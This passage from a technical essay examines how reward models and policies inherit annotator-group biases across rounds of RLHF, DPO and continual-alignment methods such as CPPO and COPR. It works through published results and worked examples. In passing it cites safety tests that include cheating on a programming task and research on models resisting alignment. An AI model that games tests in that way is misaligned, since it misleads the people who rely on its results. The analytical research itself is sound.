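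The threshold makes the result depend on the starting policy again. Suppose the direct refusal and the apology are the only two replies, and α is 5%. If the starting policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, both are above the threshold, and the optimum for evenly split users is an equal division, as it should be. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the apology falls below the threshold, and the optimum for the same users is 100 to 1 in favour of the direct refusal. The KL penalty alone would have given 99 to 1. The remedy therefore works for preferences that the source group's policy already expresses fairly often and fails for those it has nearly eliminated. Xiao and colleagues tested it only on small models and concede that their way of deciding what counts as natural text is somewhat arbitrary. The remedy also matches the reward model's preferences, including any bias that the reward model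 has inherited.

### Replies that the policy almost never writes

PPO learns only from replies that the policy generates, so a reply it never generates receives no reward, no matter how much users would like it.

Suppose the contractors' policy apologises once in a million times when it declines an invitation, and two thirds of the new users would prefer an apology. The apology's reward is then about 0.69 points higher. With β = 0.05, this difference multiplies the odds of an apology by about a million, so at the optimum the assistant apologises slightly more than half the time. But if training uses 1,000 such prompts and samples eight replies to each, there is a 99.2% chance that none of the 8,000 replies is an apology. In that case, the reward model never scores an apology. If the policy had started by apologising once in a thousand times, the same run would contain about eight apologies.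 Training could then start to make apologies more likely, which would produce more of them to reward.

If annotators compare replies that the current policy wrote, rare replies also make it harder to learn what users want. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient, which is the ratio of a reply's probability under the target policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data, averaged over the target policy's replies. For a target that apologises 70% of the time, the coefficient is 5 if the data come from a policy that apologises 10% of the time, and 490 if that policy apologises 0.1% of the time. In one guarantee they cite, the error bound grows in proportion to the coefficient and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Data from the second policy would therefore need about 9,600 times as many comparisons as data from the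 first to give the same bound.

DPO can avoid the problem because its pairs may include replies written by people or by other models, but the form of the loss still matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that if COPR fitted its target by minimising a KL divergence, it would weight each reply by the reply's current probability, so it could nearly ignore an unfamiliar reply that people prefer. They instead give every reply in the data equal weight.

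### Measured changes in values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how far preference training moves a policy in practice. They used four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and applied SFT, then preference training. For SFT they used either WildChat, with about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, with about 47,000 synthetic instructions and answers. For preference training they used about 61,000 pairs from each of two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Different starting policies were therefore trained on the same later data, as in the comparison that defines B. However, the starting policies differed in their SFT datasets rather than in a known group of users.

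To track values, the team took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its most extreme value.

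SFT changed stances early, and in different directions for different datasets. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of steps. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral, often because GPT-3.5 had refused to take a position, and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

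Preference training on UltraFeedback had smaller effects on the three topics for which the team tabulates results. PPO raised support by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate action, and DPO raised it by at most 0.07. SimPO, which is related to DPO but has no reference policy, raised it by 0.11 to 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift from standard data minimal, but that understates an increase of 0.27. They attribute the limited drift to the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets, which mostly express similar values and differ in style or length. In the formula, this means the reward difference between two stances is close to zero, so the starting odds change little.

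To test this, the team had another model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained on these pairs twice, once with the supportive replies marked as preferred and once with the opposing ones. Starting from the WildChat version of the smaller Llama model, DPO now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive replies were preferred, and opposition by 0.46 when the opposing ones were. PPO changed no stance on any topic by more than 0.14. SimPO's effect was usually in between, and it raised support for immigration by 0.15.

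Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances that the starting policy already favours and shifts it only partway towards others. The formula suggests a similar pattern, because adding 3 to a reply's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 95%, but from 1% to only 17%. The full results are less consistent, however. On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.84 when supportive replies won the pairs, and opposition by 0.90 when opposing replies won. On the death penalty, the figures were 0.30 and 0.81. Averaged over all 11 topics, the shift was 0.42 towards support and 0.49 towards opposition. When later data clearly conflict with the starting policy, DPO can override most of what SFT established.

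The contrast between DPO and PPO is also hard to interpret. The team used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, which could explain much of the difference. They attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty, but with their β of 0.05, a one-point lead in reward would outweigh almost any starting odds at the optimum. Limited sampling could also explain the stability, since a model that mostly gives neutral answers produces few opinionated ones to reward.

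The results from Alpaca fit that account. PPO raised opposition by as much as 0.54 from this more opinionated start. These figures may be wrong, because the appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models, probably through a copying error. If they are right for Llama, they allow a rough test of inheritance. Under DPO, the supportive pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53 from the WildChat start and by 0.28 from the Alpaca start. Alpaca had left the model more supportive to begin with, so the same later data narrowed the difference between the two models by 0.25.

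At the optimum, a larger β should keep the policy closer to its reference. The team found this for PPO, but for DPO they report that smaller values of β reduced the drift. The appendix supports the DPO result with a chart for one model on three topics, but gives no table of values.

Training that stops before reaching the optimum might explain it. The gradient of the DPO loss contains β as a factor, so reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first gradients ten times smaller. The run may then end long before the policy reaches its more distant optimum. But Adam, the optimiser the team used for SFT and PPO, rescales gradients and would cancel most of this difference.

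The closed-form optimum may also mislead here. Each synthetic pair has a fixed winner, and Zhang and colleagues note that DPO then keeps pushing the probability of the chosen reply towards 1 and that of the rejected reply towards 0. How close they get depends on when training stops. Until someone publishes the values behind the chart, developers shouldn't lower β under DPO to preserve a policy, or raise it to change one.

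*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a short 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, reports similar evidence from much larger models. The team applied SFT with Gemini's usual data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining. They compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on all the tests, which covered alignment dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 user prompts. The team doesn't extend the finding to other model families and warns that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

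The tests measured safety, not any group's preferences, and similar scores don't show that reinforcement learning aimed at these properties would have failed to change them. But the scores do suggest that later stages can leave much of an SFT policy's behaviour in place. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with undesirable properties from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Excluding the contractors' direct refusals from the company's SFT data might therefore not stop the assistant from learning their style.

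### Resistance and rebound

A language model may also resist alignment because of what it learned in pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected replies from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' replies, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints' replies may also just have been easier to predict, so this is modest evidence that models resist change.

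The other experiment by Ji and colleagues counts against durable inheritance. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models with more of the original training scored higher beforehand but fell faster, a pattern the team calls rebound. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

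Their explanation is that further training disturbs a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Pretraining datasets are far larger than alignment datasets, so the model loses its fit to the alignment data first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to successive rounds of safety training. It identifies the examples furthest from the aligned model's predictions as the most likely to make the model return to its pretrained behaviour.

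If this is right, a few hundred contrary examples might undo the contractors' preferences, because they too came from a small dataset used after pretraining. A preference for direct refusals could still last if direct refusals were common in the pretraining text, but a bias from that source wouldn't count towards B. But Ji and colleagues fine-tuned directly on opposing examples, with no KL penalty to keep the model near its earlier policy. Continual alignment usually includes such a penalty, so the contractors' preferences may last longer there than these experiments suggest.

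## How the starting reward model carries over

The formulas for the optimal policy take each round's rewards as given. But the company may start training its reward model from the one trained on the contractors' comparisons. In that case, the rewards can continue to favour direct refusals no matter how the company changes the reference policy.

### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They remove the layer that turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word and replace it with a layer that outputs a single number. If h(x, y) is the list of numbers in the network's last internal layer after it has processed the prompt and the reply, the score is a weighted sum of them:

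r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

A new reward model starts with the language model's internal representations, h. These affect which differences between replies it can quickly learn to score. A reward model that continues from the previous round also keeps the weights w, so it starts with a score for every possible reply, including those the new comparisons don't cover.

A single training step shows what happens to those scores. Suppose h stays fixed and a user chooses reply a over reply b. With step size η, gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights to:

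w + η · (1 − σ(r(a) − r(b))) · (h(a) − h(b))

Training changes the weight on a feature only when the compared replies differ in that feature. Suppose one number in h marks an apology and another marks the use of a first name, and the contractors' comparisons gave them weights of −0.85 and +0.85. If the new pairs differ only in the apology, and 70% of users choose the reply that has it, training moves the first weight to +0.85. The second stays at +0.85, even if most of the new users find first names too familiar. The same arithmetic explains why image classifiers stayed sensitive to yellow squares in the experiment by Salman and colleagues. In a real network h also changes, so learning about apologies may shift the score for first names, but not necessarily in the direction users want.

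The representations can carry traces of earlier alignment as well as pretraining. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same mixture of comparisons but started them from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On their benchmark, the best reward model built on the pretrained version scored 64.9, and the best built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Three others started from successive stages of Tulu 3, another post-trained version. Their averages were almost equal, but the safety score fell from 89.8 for the SFT stage to 86.0 for the DPO stage, in line with the Tulu models' own abilities. These scores measure skill rather than any group's preferences. Each is also the best of several runs, so the small gaps mean little.

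### When old scores label new replies

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers sometimes use a reward model to judge replies that no person has judged. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes methods that label a policy's own replies this way for later training. It suggests these methods may work because a reward model generalises better than a policy from the same number of comparisons.

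In COPR, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to continual alignment. They add a scoring layer to the policy, train it on human comparisons, and use it to rank unlabelled replies so that training can continue without human feedback. If the company did this in Japan, the layer would rank any unlabelled pair that differed in the use of first names as the contractors would have, and the next round would use that ranking as new evidence. COPR also doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. Its linear version gives the better of two replies a reward of ½ and the worse one −½, so a lead of 0.01 points in the old scores counts as much as a lead of three.

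*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that a reward model retrained on all of its own labels would perform exactly as it did before, so its method keeps only high-confidence labels. This filter should remove many random mistakes, but it does not account for whose preferences produced the scores, because confidence depends on how far apart the scores are. With a threshold of 80%, the filter would drop a preference that 70% of the contractors shared and keep one that 90% shared.

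Each label also records only the winner, so a preference shared by 90% of the contractors appears unanimous in the new data. Suppose the filter keeps 10,000 pairs, all won by the direct refusal, and the company adds 1,000 human comparisons in which 70% of the new users choose the apology. Direct refusals then win 94% of the combined data, and the updated reward model would favour them more strongly than the contractors did.

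Old scores can also remain in stored data. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this on a simulated walking task, using poor-quality data that started with a reward of zero. Performance was worse when those zeros stayed fixed than when they changed with each update of the reward model. Rescoring stored replies in every round should help the company, but only with preferences that the new comparisons have already corrected.

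### One-word answers from ten reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence that reward models keep traces of the models they are built on. They studied ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

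Their method grew out of exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete reply to a question. Because the search covers every token, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In earlier work, the team had used it with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

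For the ten models, the team narrowed the search to words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). The team ranked 263 of these words by reward under 54 phrasings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

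On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. This matters because a model that gave "love" a high score everywhere would have ranked it highly as the worst thing too. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43), meaning that the averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation.

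Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. They had an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score such words highly.

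Christian and colleagues then looked for the agency and communion pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. The same contrast, including the reversal, appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. At least for these two models, the difference began before any preference training.

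### The log-ratio score

To compare two language models over their whole shared vocabulary, the team used the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If a model π₂ were the result of training π₁ with a reward and a KL penalty, the reward would have to be:

r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt. DPO relies on the same relation during training, but the formula doesn't require π₂ to have been trained from π₁. It works for almost any pair of models, as long as π₁ gives some probability to every reply π₂ can produce. For example, with Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

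The raw ratio has a practical flaw. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 20% of the time and Llama does so 60% of the time, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.1. For a meaningless string with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, it is 6.9, although neither model would ever print the string. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

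MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

MWLR stands for mixture-weighted log-ratio. In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.44 and the string scores about three billionths. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every score, which reverses the ranking.

To check the score, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They then used MWLR to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. When the test used the same chat format as the training, those ten words ranked as the top ten.

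In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Single tokens can still be misleading, because several of the highest scores went to fragments such as "Har", which could be the start of "Harmony", a communion word.

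### How long the difference lasts

The ten public models differ in size, data and training method, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started one series of reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Gemma 2 2B, both instruction-tuned, and used the same comparisons and settings for each. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons drawn from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

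With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then levelled off without closing. Both models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one ranking "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based one ranking "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. Across the finished models, the gap was smaller with larger datasets, and about 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. The source of the data made little difference.

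These two results are hard to fit together. The gap stopped narrowing after 4,000 steps, which at 16 comparisons per step is about 64,000 comparisons, less than one pass through the Skywork data. It is odd that another 30,000 or so should nearly close it. The datasets differ and chance may have played a part, so 100,000 is better read as a rough figure for this setup than as a threshold.

With other starting models, the differences were more persistent. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow on the Skywork data, and gaps remained after training on the largest set of comparisons. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a retention penalty that preserves the base model's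 ability to generate text. The penalty may also have preserved the base model's values, but nobody has tested this by training the same models without it.

The team's own training used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training every weight might have removed more of the difference. The training curves also come from a single question about the greatest thing ever. Few ordinary preference datasets are likely to contain comparisons directly relevant to that question, so one would expect the curves to plateau.

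Policies also keep traces of the model they start from. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied tact in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. In one scenario, someone asks an expert about a cake that the expert privately rates from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say. The team used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

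Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on two preference datasets, using DPO and PPO, for a total of eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than training on HH-RLHF, which led to more weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge.

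Under PPO, all four combinations converged on one measure, ending with a similar balance between appearing honest and appearing kind. Under DPO, Qwen stayed much further towards honesty. The PPO runs may have converged because they all used the same reward model. If so, an unbiased reward model might partly correct a biased starting policy, while a biased reward model might move different policies towards the same bias.

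### From base models to groups of users

Neither study varied a group of users. Christian and colleagues varied the model that a reward model was built on, so the gap they found does not measure B, the inherited group bias. Their design is close, however, because they kept the later comparisons the same and measured the difference that remained. Their result shows that training on human comparisons does not automatically erase the starting model's influence, even when two reward models learn from identical data.

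The size of the effect may not carry over. Pretraining uses far more text than the contractors could judge, so a value acquired there is probably harder to remove than a preference for direct refusals. Ji and colleagues' finding that models lose alignment training more easily than pretraining supports this. But Christian and colleagues started from language models, which have no trained scoring layer, whereas a reward model that continues from the contractors' round already has one fitted to their choices. The group effect could therefore be weaker in the representations and stronger in the scores.

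The company could test this by training two reward models from the same language model, one on the contractors' comparisons and the other on an equal number from the new users. It would then train both further on the same later data and track the gap between their scores. This would need no policy training, so it would take much less compute than measuring B in full.

### When the policy and the reward model agree

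If the starting policy and the starting reward model share a bias, it can't be detected from the usual training metrics. Suppose the reward model still scores direct refusals 0.85 points above apologies, the gap it learned from the contractors, while 70% of the new users prefer apologies. With starting odds of 9 to 1 in favor of direct refusal and β = 1, the optimal policy refuses directly 95% of the time, up from 90%. The average reward still rises by 0.05, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.02.

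If the reward model had learned the new users' preference instead, the average reward would rise by 0.09, with a divergence of 0.05. Measured by a reward that fits the new users' preferences, the first run lowers the average by 0.05, even though both runs look like successful training. The KL penalty can't detect this drop because the biased policy has hardly changed.

Developers also have a good reason to pair a policy with a related reward model. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on one policy, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. The policy's average score on nine standard tasks was 54.1 before PPO. Well-trained reward models from the Tulu family raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7 when the prompts were like those they had trained on. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The reward models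 didn't score the tasks, so the advantage of a related pair is real, but the tasks didn't measure whether the pair favoured a particular group.

Related models may also share a style. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' replies to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a model from a given family ranked that family's replies slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

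A later study, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), complicates this finding. It tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies typical of a particular language model. For 4,800 replies, the study measured how much more probable each reply was under one model than under the median of nine others, adjusting for length, and correlated this difference with five reward models' scores. The correlations were often statistically significant but averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value.

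The correlations don't show clear favouritism towards a reward model's own base. For the four reward models whose base was among the models tested, the correlations with that base's style were 0.19, 0.11, 0.06 and −0.05. Two of these reward models were trained with the same Skywork process, one on Llama and the other on Qwen. Their correlations with Llama 3.1 8B's style were 0.19 and 0.17, so the choice of base made little difference.

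For all five reward models, the highest positive correlation was with the style of Qwen2.5 7B. One of the five dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it can't have learned this from Qwen2.5's replies. Perhaps that style overlaps with qualities that annotators reward. Fein and colleagues reasonably warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model is biased towards the policy's style. But their figures suggest that a reward model from another family could have the same bias.

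*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that general reward benchmarks are not a sufficient guide to social bias. Among five reward models examined closely, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. The company therefore can't learn much from a high accuracy or safety score about whether a reward model still prefers the contractors' way of declining an invitation. COPR's scoring layer is an even weaker check because it shares a network with the policy it scores. To check for this bias, the company needs evidence from people in the later group.

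### Would enough new data remove the bias?

Training on new users' comparisons can, in principle, remove the starting reward model's influence. If the comparisons cover every difference that matters and training continues until the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum, the fitted score differences depend on the data and not on the starting weights. The Llama and Gemma result supports this: a gap rooted in pretraining nearly disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons. A preference that came from a few thousand contractor judgements might need far fewer.

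The total number of comparisons can be misleading. If only one comparison in a thousand sets a first name against a surname, 100,000 comparisons contain about 100 of them. That is enough to reveal a clear majority to someone who looks for it, but it is a tiny part of the training signal, and developers often stop after one or two passes through the data. Adding more pairs about other topics, such as apologies, would not help.

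Collecting that much feedback from a later group may also take a long time, especially for a company that must split its budget among users in three countries. If the company fills the gap with labels from the old reward model, the dataset grows without adding evidence about that group.

The objection therefore holds for preferences that later users have judged often and directly. For other preferences, the company would do better to collect its next comparisons on pairs that the old reward model scores far apart and that no new user has judged.

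## What methods against forgetting preserve

If later training were free to move the company's models, enough feedback from Brazil, Egypt and Japan could eventually outweigh the contractors' preferences. Methods against forgetting deliberately restrict that movement. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe continual alignment as minimising a loss with three parts:

loss on current preferences + λ · (departure from earlier policies) − γ · (memory of earlier preferences)

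They describe the aim as preserving "historically validated alignment behavior". The middle term would also preserve the contractors' direct refusals, even though nobody checked those with users in Japan.

CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign each use their own version of this loss. Their developers divided the test data by topic, task or dataset and never by user group, so although the scores below are measured, any claims about contractors and new users are inferred from the formulas.

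### A penalty on the reward model

CPPO needs a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues carry it from round to round with a retention penalty called memory aware synapses (MAS). It closely resembles an older method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, write as:

loss on new data + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is one weight of the network, θᵢ,old is its value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier task depended on that weight. The penalty for changing a weight grows with Fᵢ, so unimportant weights can change with almost no penalty.

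To see what this does to a disagreement between groups, shrink the reward model to a single weight w, the lead of the direct refusal over the apology, and set its importance to 1. Suppose 80% of the contractors preferred the direct refusal, so w starts at ln 4, or about 1.39. The company then collects 100 comparisons from new users, and 80 of them favour the apology. With the penalty (λ/2)(w − ln 4)² added to the summed log loss, training settles where:

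100 · (σ(w) − 0.2) = λ · (ln 4 − w)

The left side is the pull of the new comparisons and the right side is the pull of the old score. Without a penalty, w falls to −ln 4, and the model correctly predicts that 20% of users prefer the direct refusal. With λ = 10, it predicts 39%. With λ = 50, it predicts 63%, so it still scores the direct refusal higher even though 80% of the new users rejected it.

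If the reward model had started from the new users' preference, the penalty would have had no effect, and the prediction would have been 20% for any λ. The starting model therefore accounts for 19 percentage points of the prediction when λ is 10 and 43 when λ is 50.

More feedback helps in this example only because the loss is summed over comparisons. With λ = 50 and the same 80% majority, the two scores become equal after about 231 comparisons, and the prediction falls to 31% after 1,000. Developers usually average the loss over a batch, and if they add a fixed penalty to that average, the number of comparisons cancels out. A λ of 0.5 on the averaged loss would leave the prediction at 63% whether the company collected a hundred comparisons or a million.

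In the CPPO experiment, the penalty seemed to do little harm, since it roughly halved the reward model's forgetting and barely affected its accuracy on new subjects. Policies trained with ordinary PPO ended with an average score of 2.61 when the reward model had the penalty and 2.50 when it didn't, although the runs varied by about 0.2. But people want much the same things from a summary whatever the post is about, so the two sets of comparisons were unlikely to pull a weight in opposite directions, whereas the company's comparisons would.

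### CPPO and the five kinds of reply

The usual way to retain an old policy is to subtract its KL divergence from the new one. Zhang and colleagues object that this preserves everything, when only the behaviour that earns high rewards is worth keeping. CPPO instead gives every sampled reply two weights of its own. Leaving out a term that trains PPO's estimates of future reward, the objective is:

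maximise E[α(y) · L_PPO(y) − κ(y) · (log π(y | x) − log πₜ₋₁(y | x))²]

L_PPO is PPO's ordinary objective, α(y) is the learning weight and κ(y) is the retention weight. The squared term compares the two policies only on the tokens of the sampled reply, which takes far less memory than a full KL divergence.

The weights depend on how a reply compares with the rest of its batch. A probability or reward counts as high if it is at least k standard deviations above the mean, and low if it is at least k below.

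| Type of reply | Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | One or both in the middle | One or both in the middle | 1 | 1 |

One version of CPPO sets the weights with a fixed formula, and another finds them with a small optimisation for each batch.

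Suppose the assistant rarely apologises and its reward model still scores apologies as the contractors did. An apology then has a low probability and a low reward, so CPPO classes it as noise and learns less from it than PPO would. The direct refusal is common and well rewarded, so CPPO both reinforces it and protects it from change. If the reward model has instead learned the new users' preference, CPPO classes the apology as high-variance and promotes it, and classes the direct refusal as overfitted and helps to remove it. By this reasoning, CPPO would speed up the correction of an inherited bias when the reward model is right and slow it down when the reward model is wrong. In the single-weight example, λ = 10 gives the first outcome and λ = 50 the second.

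The effect is limited because most replies are normal. Zhang and colleagues cite an inequality by which fewer than 1 in 1 + k² replies can exceed the upper threshold, so for k = 2 each special type covers at most a fifth of the batch. Also, an apology that the policy never samples has no type.

The theory also assumes that the current reward model will agree with the previous one about earlier prompts, so Zhang and colleagues use the current model to decide which old behaviour to protect. With a new group of users, the two models might disagree. That could be an advantage, because the method would then protect the old behaviour that the new users also like.

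The team split a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries by forum. The first round had 52,243 training comparisons about posts from a relationships forum, and the second had 40,291 about posts from 28 other categories, such as books, travel and cooking. Only iterated RLHF could use the first round's data in the second. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the summaries.

| Method | Final score on all posts | Score lost on relationship posts |
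|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.61 | 0.080 |
| Iterated RLHF on both rounds' data | 2.67 | 0.061 |
| HN-PPO, the best of the other continual methods | 2.85 | 0.028 |
| CPPO, fixed formula | 3.10 | −0.164 |
| CPPO, optimised weights | 3.21 | −0.161 |

The negative figures mean that CPPO improved on relationship posts while training on other subjects. If the two rounds had come from groups that disagreed, such a gain could have been a sign of inherited bias. The scores probably overstate CPPO's performance somewhat. The same reward model gave human-written summaries only 2.90, but people who rated summaries of 100 posts gave the human-written ones 4.90 and those from a larger CPPO model 4.73. CPPO's summaries also shared fewer words with the reference summaries than those from iterated RLHF did.

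Selective retention mattered a good deal. When the team set the retention weight to 1 for every reply, the score on the second round's posts fell to 2.52, below the 2.69 of plain PPO. Retaining every reply equally hindered learning in the second round even though the two rounds' preferences were similar.

### COPR and its stored targets

COPR comes from much of the same team and trains the policy without a reinforcement learning loop. Zhang and colleagues start from the optimal policy of a KL-penalised round. Nobody can compute that policy's probabilities exactly, because they involve a sum over all possible replies, so COPR considers only the set Y of replies that the dataset contains for a prompt. The target share of each reply within that set is:

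P*ₜ(y) = πₜ₋₁(y) · exp(Aₜ(y)/β) / Σ πₜ₋₁(y′) · exp(Aₜ(y′)/β)

The sum runs over the replies y′ in Y. The advantage Aₜ replaces the reward and comes from the human ranking. With two replies, the winner gets +ρ and the loser −ρ, where ρ is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages one third. Because the advantage is bounded, no reply's target share is zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's shares and the target shares.

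Suppose the policy was evenly split between direct refusals and apologies before the contractors' round, and both β and ρ are one third. When a contractor chooses the direct refusal, the target odds for that response become e² to 1, a probability of 88%. If a new user later chooses the apology for the same prompt, the formula multiplies those odds by e⁻², so the new user's target is only back to 50% because it already includes the contractor's preference.

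The stored constraints add a second influence. COPR keeps some examples from each round together with their target shares, and in every later round it requires:

average squared error on the examples of round i ≤ dᵢ

The limit dᵢ is the error at the start of the current round, so the policy must continue to fit the old targets at least as well as it did then. To enforce this, the developer adds the excess error to the loss, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ. The multiplier grows while the error exceeds the limit and shrinks once the error is back within it.

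The contractors' optimum therefore remains a target in every later round. In the example, a multiplier held at 1 would produce a compromise of about 75% direct refusals, between the old target of 88% and the new one of 50%. But COPR adjusts the multiplier, and if 75% fits the old target worse than the starting policy did, the multiplier keeps rising and pushes the policy back. Given enough training, the constraint would prevent any overall movement towards the new users on prompts like the stored ones.

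Several things could weaken this effect. The limit applies to an average, so a better fit on other stored examples could offset a worse fit on refusals. A short run may end before the multiplier has grown much. If the contractors' prompts are in English and the new ones are in Portuguese, Arabic and Japanese, the policy can also satisfy both sets of targets by refusing differently in each language. Users in Cairo or São Paulo who write to the assistant in English would then be the most likely to lose out, because they would get the refusal behavior learned from the contractors.

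On the team's three-task benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with COPR scored nearly as well as a model retrained by iterated RLHF.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 |

The figures for iterated RLHF varied by 0.04 to 0.07, so its lead over COPR may not be real. COPR's backward transfer was −0.019, compared with −0.024 for DPO with replay.

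When Zhang and colleagues removed the constraints, the average fell to 0.712 and backward transfer to −0.056, the largest loss from removing any one component. Replacing the constraints with ordinary replay gave an average of 0.752 and backward transfer of −0.025. The constraints, which would preserve the contractors' optimum, therefore also contribute the most to the benchmark results.

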